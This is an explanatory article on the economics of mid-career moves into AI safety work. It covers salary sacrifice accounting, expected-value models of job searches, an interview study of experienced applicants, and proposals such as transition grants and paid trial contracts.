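Both arguments apply to every kind of charity. Results are especially hard to measure in AI safety, so donors may be more tempted to judge an organisation there by its staff's sacrifices. But those sacrifices show only that the staff believe in their work, and the staff could be wrong.

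### Counting salary sacrifice as a donation

Another proposal is for charities to account for salary sacrifice as a donation to the employer. Salary sacrifice here means the gap between the market rate and the lower pay a person accepts, not the formal payroll arrangement that has the same name in some countries.

Suppose a worker who could earn $150,000 a year accepts $90,000 from a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety jobs, giving up $60,000 a year before tax. If the nonprofit spends $500,000 and trains 50 people, it will report a cost of $10,000 per person. Including the worker's forgone $60,000 raises that to $11,200. An otherwise identical nonprofit that pays the full $150,000 must spend $560,000, so it looks 12 per cent more expensive although both use the same resources. The proposal would credit 89 per cent of the cheaper nonprofit's result to its donors and 11 per cent to the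 worker.

The worker's take-home pay falls by less than $60,000, because they would have paid tax on the money. At a marginal rate of 35 per cent, it falls by $39,000. Depending on the country, accepting a lower salary can therefore be more tax-efficient than taking the full salary and donating part of it, though the worker may get a smaller pension.

If only one charity adopted this accounting, it would look worse than its rivals, so supporters want large donors to require it of all charities. They also hope that charities will eventually offer market pay and let staff choose how much to give back. 80,000 Hours already publishes how much some staff give up beyond the discount built into its pay scale.

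Critics made several objections:

- People who would have accepted $90,000 might keep more if they started with $150,000 and had to give up $60,000 deliberately. Charities would then need more money or have to employ fewer people.
- A charity should pay whatever achieves the most per dollar, even if companies pay more. Supporters answer that evaluators could still count the market rate when comparing charities.
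- Contributions can overlap. If a donor pays for a manager without whom ten volunteers would achieve nothing, the donor and the volunteers may each be essential, so their shares needn't add up to 100 per cent.
- Publishing what staff give up could invade their privacy or press them to give more. Reporting only a total for each charity would reduce this problem, but in a very small team colleagues could still work out who gave what.

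Under the formula, someone on full market pay also gets no credit, even if they do the job much better than anyone else would. A pay cut may not count towards a giving pledge, either. According to one participant in the debate, Giving What We Can's pledge counts forgone salary only when the employee chose a reduction they could reverse, at a charity they believe is highly effective. A fixed offer of $90,000 probably wouldn't qualify.

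Supporters developed the proposal using examples such as malaria nets and animal welfare, where charities can estimate the cost per life saved or animal helped. The proposal would work for an AI safety training programme that counts its graduates, but not for a think tank trying to improve a treaty, because the think tank has no comparable unit to count. It could still publish the total pay its staff forgo, if it could work out what they would earn elsewhere.

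## What the drop costs, and whom it keeps out

Suppose a worker earning $180,000 a year takes an AI safety job that pays $110,000. If the new salary rises by $10,000 a year and the old one would have stayed flat, the gap shrinks from $70,000 in the first year to $30,000 in the fifth, and the worker earns $250,000 less over five years. If the new salary also stays flat, the difference is $350,000.

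The worker also has to find the job. Suppose they quit and search unpaid for six months, giving up $90,000, with a 20 per cent chance of success. They pay for the search whatever happens, but take the lower salary only if someone hires them. In thousands of dollars, an attempt therefore costs on average

$$90+0.2\times 250=140$$

With one success in five attempts, applicants together spend $450,000 on searches for each person hired, and most of that comes from people who don't get a job.

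This leaves out tax, discounting (giving less weight to money that comes later) and the chance of returning to the old career. Someone who went back to $180,000 after two years would lose $130,000 in pay, not $250,000. Someone who failed and couldn't get their old salary back would lose more than the $90,000.

A search can take a lot of time even for people who keep working. The operations director MATS hired in 2025 had spent about 740 hours on the career change by the end of 2024, according to *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025). That is more than 18 working weeks, worth about $67,000 at the invented worker's hourly rate. Only 11 per cent of the time went on job applications, while about two-thirds went on courses, coaching, conferences, reading and conversations. Some of the rest was paid contract work.

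### Why try something that will probably fail?

Suppose the invented worker thinks the new job would do as much good as donating $200,000 a year, and values that good as much as their own money. Five years in the job would be worth $1 million to them. A 20 per cent chance of getting those five years is worth $200,000, which is $60,000 more than the attempt costs. By their own values they are right to try, even though they will probably fail. They would break even with a 12 per cent chance.

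*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* turns this reasoning into a model. Vacancies arrive at random during the search, which ends when the person gets a job or runs out of time. The expected value of trying is

$$\text{EV}=\frac{1-e^{-(rp+\rho)\ell}}{rp+\rho}\left(\frac{rp\,\Delta u}{\rho}-c\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of vacancies a year, $p$ the chance of getting each one, $\ell$ the longest search the person can afford, in years, $c$ the yearly cost of searching and $\rho$ the discount rate. $\Delta u$ is how much more a year in the new job is worth to the person than a year in the old one, counting pay, donations and the good the work does. The fraction in front is always positive, so the attempt is worthwhile if the bracket is positive. It breaks even when

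$$p^*=\frac{c\rho}{r\,\Delta u}$$

For the invented worker with no pay rises, $\Delta u$ is $130,000 and $c$ is $180,000. With 24 suitable vacancies a year and a discount rate of 0.2, roughly a five-year horizon, the break-even chance is 1.2 per cent per application, or about 13 per cent over six months. This second formula doesn't include the length of the search, so having enough savings to search for longer doesn't make a bad gamble worth taking.

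Several of the model's assumptions make trying look better than it is. It treats applications as independent, but someone who lacks the context for one job probably lacks it for the next. It gives every dollar the same weight, although losing $90,000 hurts a person with a mortgage and modest savings far more than a rich one. It also assumes that people who fail get their old job back, which the post calls optimistic. The model also leaves out job satisfaction, which could bias the result either way. One commenter donated to animal welfare but was considering work in AI safety, so they would have to compare two different kinds of good.

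Elsewhere on the EA Forum, an experienced professional asked whether it made sense "to take a 70% pay cut". That would reduce a $180,000 salary to $54,000, less than any of the advertised salaries compared earlier. One commenter suggested avoiding a lasting cut by taking one to three months' leave, going down to 60 or 80 per cent of normal hours, or doing a few hundred hours of paid project work a year. Another commenter had turned down a job that paid 25 per cent less because they thought the skills they would learn there made up for only a small part of the cut.

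### When someone else would have done the job

The calculation so far includes all the good the worker would do in the job. If the runner-up would have done 80 per cent as much good, the worker adds only $40,000 of value a year, or $200,000 over five years. A 20 per cent chance of adding $200,000 is worth $40,000, far less than the $140,000 cost of trying.

Applicants don't know how good the runner-up is, so the post treats each applicant as a random draw from the pool and assumes that employers always pick the best. In an example with ten jobs and 1,000 applicants, the average applicant would do $100,000 worth of good a year. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which some people are very good but extreme outliers are rare, the ten people hired would average about $556,000. One more applicant would raise the total for all ten jobs by about $1,000 a year and have a 1 per cent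 chance of being hired. Being hired therefore adds $1,000 divided by 0.01, or $100,000, however many people apply, which is less than a fifth of what the average hire in this example achieves.

The best success rate for the field is different because the post doesn't count applicants' lost pay as a loss to the field. It counts only the good that people stop doing while they search. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer who donates $18,000 a year, so six months without donations costs charities $9,000. With 1,000 applicants for the ten jobs, one more applicant adds about $5,000 of good over five years, which is less than the loss. With 300 applicants, one more adds about $17,000. The gain equals the loss at about 560 applicants, a success rate of 1.8 per cent.

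The invented worker needs at least a 12 per cent chance of success, so in this case the field would benefit from more attempts than sensible people would make. This conclusion assumes that Alice's old job did no good apart from her donations. If she were a hospital doctor, society would lose more from each failed search, and the best number of applicants would be lower.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, with people continuing to apply long after the field has stopped benefiting. This can happen when a few applicants are vastly better than the rest, because someone chosen from a huge crowd may well be one of them. In one type of distribution with such outliers, the value of being hired grows in proportion to $K^{1/\alpha}$, where $K$ is the number of applicants and a lower $\alpha$ means more extreme outliers. With $\alpha=2$, four times as many applicants doubles the value of being hired.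 In one such case in the post, the best pool is about 30,000 applicants, but more than 400,000 people would apply. In a revised version, the figures are about 11,600 and 178,000.

Nobody has measured how unevenly ability is spread among applicants, so these numbers are no guide to the real field. The post also exaggerates the gap between what is worthwhile for Alice and for the field. It calculates that another application is worthwhile for Alice if it adds an expected $690 a year, but worthwhile for the field only if it adds $18,000. The $18,000 figure assumes an extremely long search. For a six-month search and a discount rate of one third, the post's formula gives about $2,800, still four times Alice's threshold.

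The post advises people to donate instead, unless they have strong evidence that they are exceptional. It also recommends that people apply for a few jobs before quitting, and that employers publish acceptance rates for each stage and level of seniority. A commenter gave the operations director similar advice, because they thought staying in the old career and donating would do more good than years of job hunting. The director agreed that it might, but was partly burnt out and wanted to be personally involved.

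### What experienced applicants reported in 2026

The model assumes that employers can tell who the best applicants are. The 2026 interview study of experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety gives reasons to doubt this. The interviewees were 18 people making a serious effort to switch and seven organisation leaders or recruitment specialists. Most of the 18 came through publicity for the interviewers' previous article, on problems in hiring generalists, so people with bad experiences may be over-represented.

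The switchers had 15 years of experience on average, and some had more than 30. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. The study didn't measure rank or pay before and after the switch, and it didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking.

Employers described being overwhelmed by applications. One had received 670 for a single special projects job. Estimates of the time spent on each applicant ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so a first look at all 670 would take between about six hours and more than a working week. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed good enough to advance immediately. Employers also have some reason to distrust CVs. Some had met applicants who couldn't discuss the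 experience they had listed, and one organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials.

Seven of the switchers thought employers were too cautious. Some had heard employers say outright that they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know their earlier work. The interviewers estimated that if 500 people each spent four hours on an application, the total would be 2,000 hours, only four of them spent by the person hired.

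Candidates also struggled to work out what employers wanted to see. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to judge credentials from outside, and nine candidates didn't know which of their credentials mattered. Someone with ten years in product development was told to build something to prove they had initiative, but nobody could say what to build or whom it would impress. A commenter on the article with more than 20 years' experience in public health had repeatedly heard that government employees were too rigid for AI safety. They replied that public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information and money.

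Seven of the switchers could no longer justify putting more into the attempt. Three had received career transition grants, which cover living costs during the move, or paid fellowships. Five were building their own projects and three more were exploring the idea. Some of them had registered organisations or started consultancies after months of applications. These groups may overlap, so the numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate. Starting a project also doesn't necessarily mean that a job search failed. One interviewee worried about many small, disconnected efforts, but also thought that trying many things at once might be the best strategy available.

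### Who can afford to wait

Freelancers can fit unpaid work around paid work more easily than most people, but even they find it hard. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, the web designer Emily Marais describes six months of treating paid work "like a side project". As a volunteer, Marais researched users' needs and redesigned an events page for AISafety.com, and rebranded and rebuilt the website of another group, IAIGA. Career advisers had encouraged this volunteering. By June 2026 it had led to some promising conversations but no paid contract in the field.

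Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, asked in reply whether the system favors people who can afford long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of Alston's career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn money. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate, since the field's funding comes from a small pool of donors and is uncertain too. That could justify choosing people who can cope with an insecure job, but someone may cope well with a one-year contract and still be unable to go six months without pay.

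Another commenter, Leonie W, had been unemployed for 15 months and looking for operations work with a social purpose for more than six months. A software engineer who volunteered for a small AI group would "happily take a big pay cut" to work on it full time, but wasn't willing to do the huge amount of work needed to get a paid post.

Some people doubted that the field was losing people it needed. Cathy Bogaart, who has worked in communications for more than 20 years, including for AI safety organisations, suggested that if better-qualified people were filling the jobs, the system was working. A commenter, DW11, argued that if demand for generalists were really so high, they wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that generalist vacancies can attract hundreds of applicants and still leave employers unable to find anyone suitable.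 The people who would have suited those jobs may already have given up.

Cultural barriers, as well as money, can make waiting harder. Khvostov argued in an EA Forum comment that mid-career people from outside the English-speaking world face additional obstacles because much of the field's material assumes familiarity with EA culture and American or British career norms.

### Making the attempt cheaper

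Transition grants reduce the applicant's cost of searching but not the later pay cut. A $60,000 grant would lower the invented worker's average cost from $140,000 to $80,000. If the funder gave the same grant to everyone who tried and one in five succeeded, it would spend $300,000 per person hired, more than the $250,000 needed to make up the successful worker's lost salary for five years. But a higher salary doesn't help someone who can't afford to look for the job, and a funder that chose people well enough to double the success rate would spend only $150,000 per hire.

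*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* recommends that people treat a grant decision as information and keep their current job if a major funder turns them down. This works only if funders judge outsiders well. One person in the interview study who made the switch found the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside, so a rejection may partly reflect not knowing how to apply.

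Short paid contracts would let both sides find out more about each other for less money. Mark Aiken, replying to Marais, suggested hiring outsiders to write a communications strategy, streamline recruitment or review legal templates. The organisation would get something useful even if the person didn't suit it, and the person would have work to show the next employer. The operations director, for example, applied for a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then hired them on contract to create its first operations budget. Someone there later gave them a reference for the MATS job.

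The invented worker could do a contract like that in the evenings and give up none of the $90,000, provided their employer allowed it. Another commenter proposed a full-time trial, taking on someone "reasonably good" for three months rather than spending three months on recruitment. This would suit an unemployed applicant, but someone with a secure job would have to resign before knowing whether the new one would last.

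*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends that the field approach people instead of waiting for applications. Its model is Praxis, whose organisers used competition results to find champion debaters and invited them to two days of talks and discussions about AI safety. Afterwards the organisers helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programmes. The post recommends similar events for physicists, mathematicians and communications professionals, followed by transition grants and introductions to possible co-founders. Choosing people by their record would spare them some of the work of proving themselves, but in fields such as operations management there is no measure of ability nearly as clear as debate results.

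The commenter on this post who defended hardship as a test of commitment doubted that organisers could tell before a workshop who really cared about the mission. The commenter also worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy. The post's author replied that changing careers is still a big decision, so people who don't care about the work will probably stay where they are.

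That is a good answer where the new job pays less, as it would for the invented worker. The $70,000 pay cut in the first year already tests commitment, and six unpaid months would mostly test whether someone has savings. The answer is less convincing for well-paid jobs, which might attract people who care little about AI risk. Employers offering those jobs would need another test, such as a paid trial.

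The author also conceded to a commenter struggling to move into the field that the plan does nothing about low pay or the shortage of remote jobs. Better-paid vacancies can attract experienced people without any workshop. A mid-career generalist at a traditional grantmaker commented on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* that they had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years and became serious about it after seeing a Coefficient Giving hiring round on LinkedIn. They noted that Coefficient Giving "pays quite competitively".
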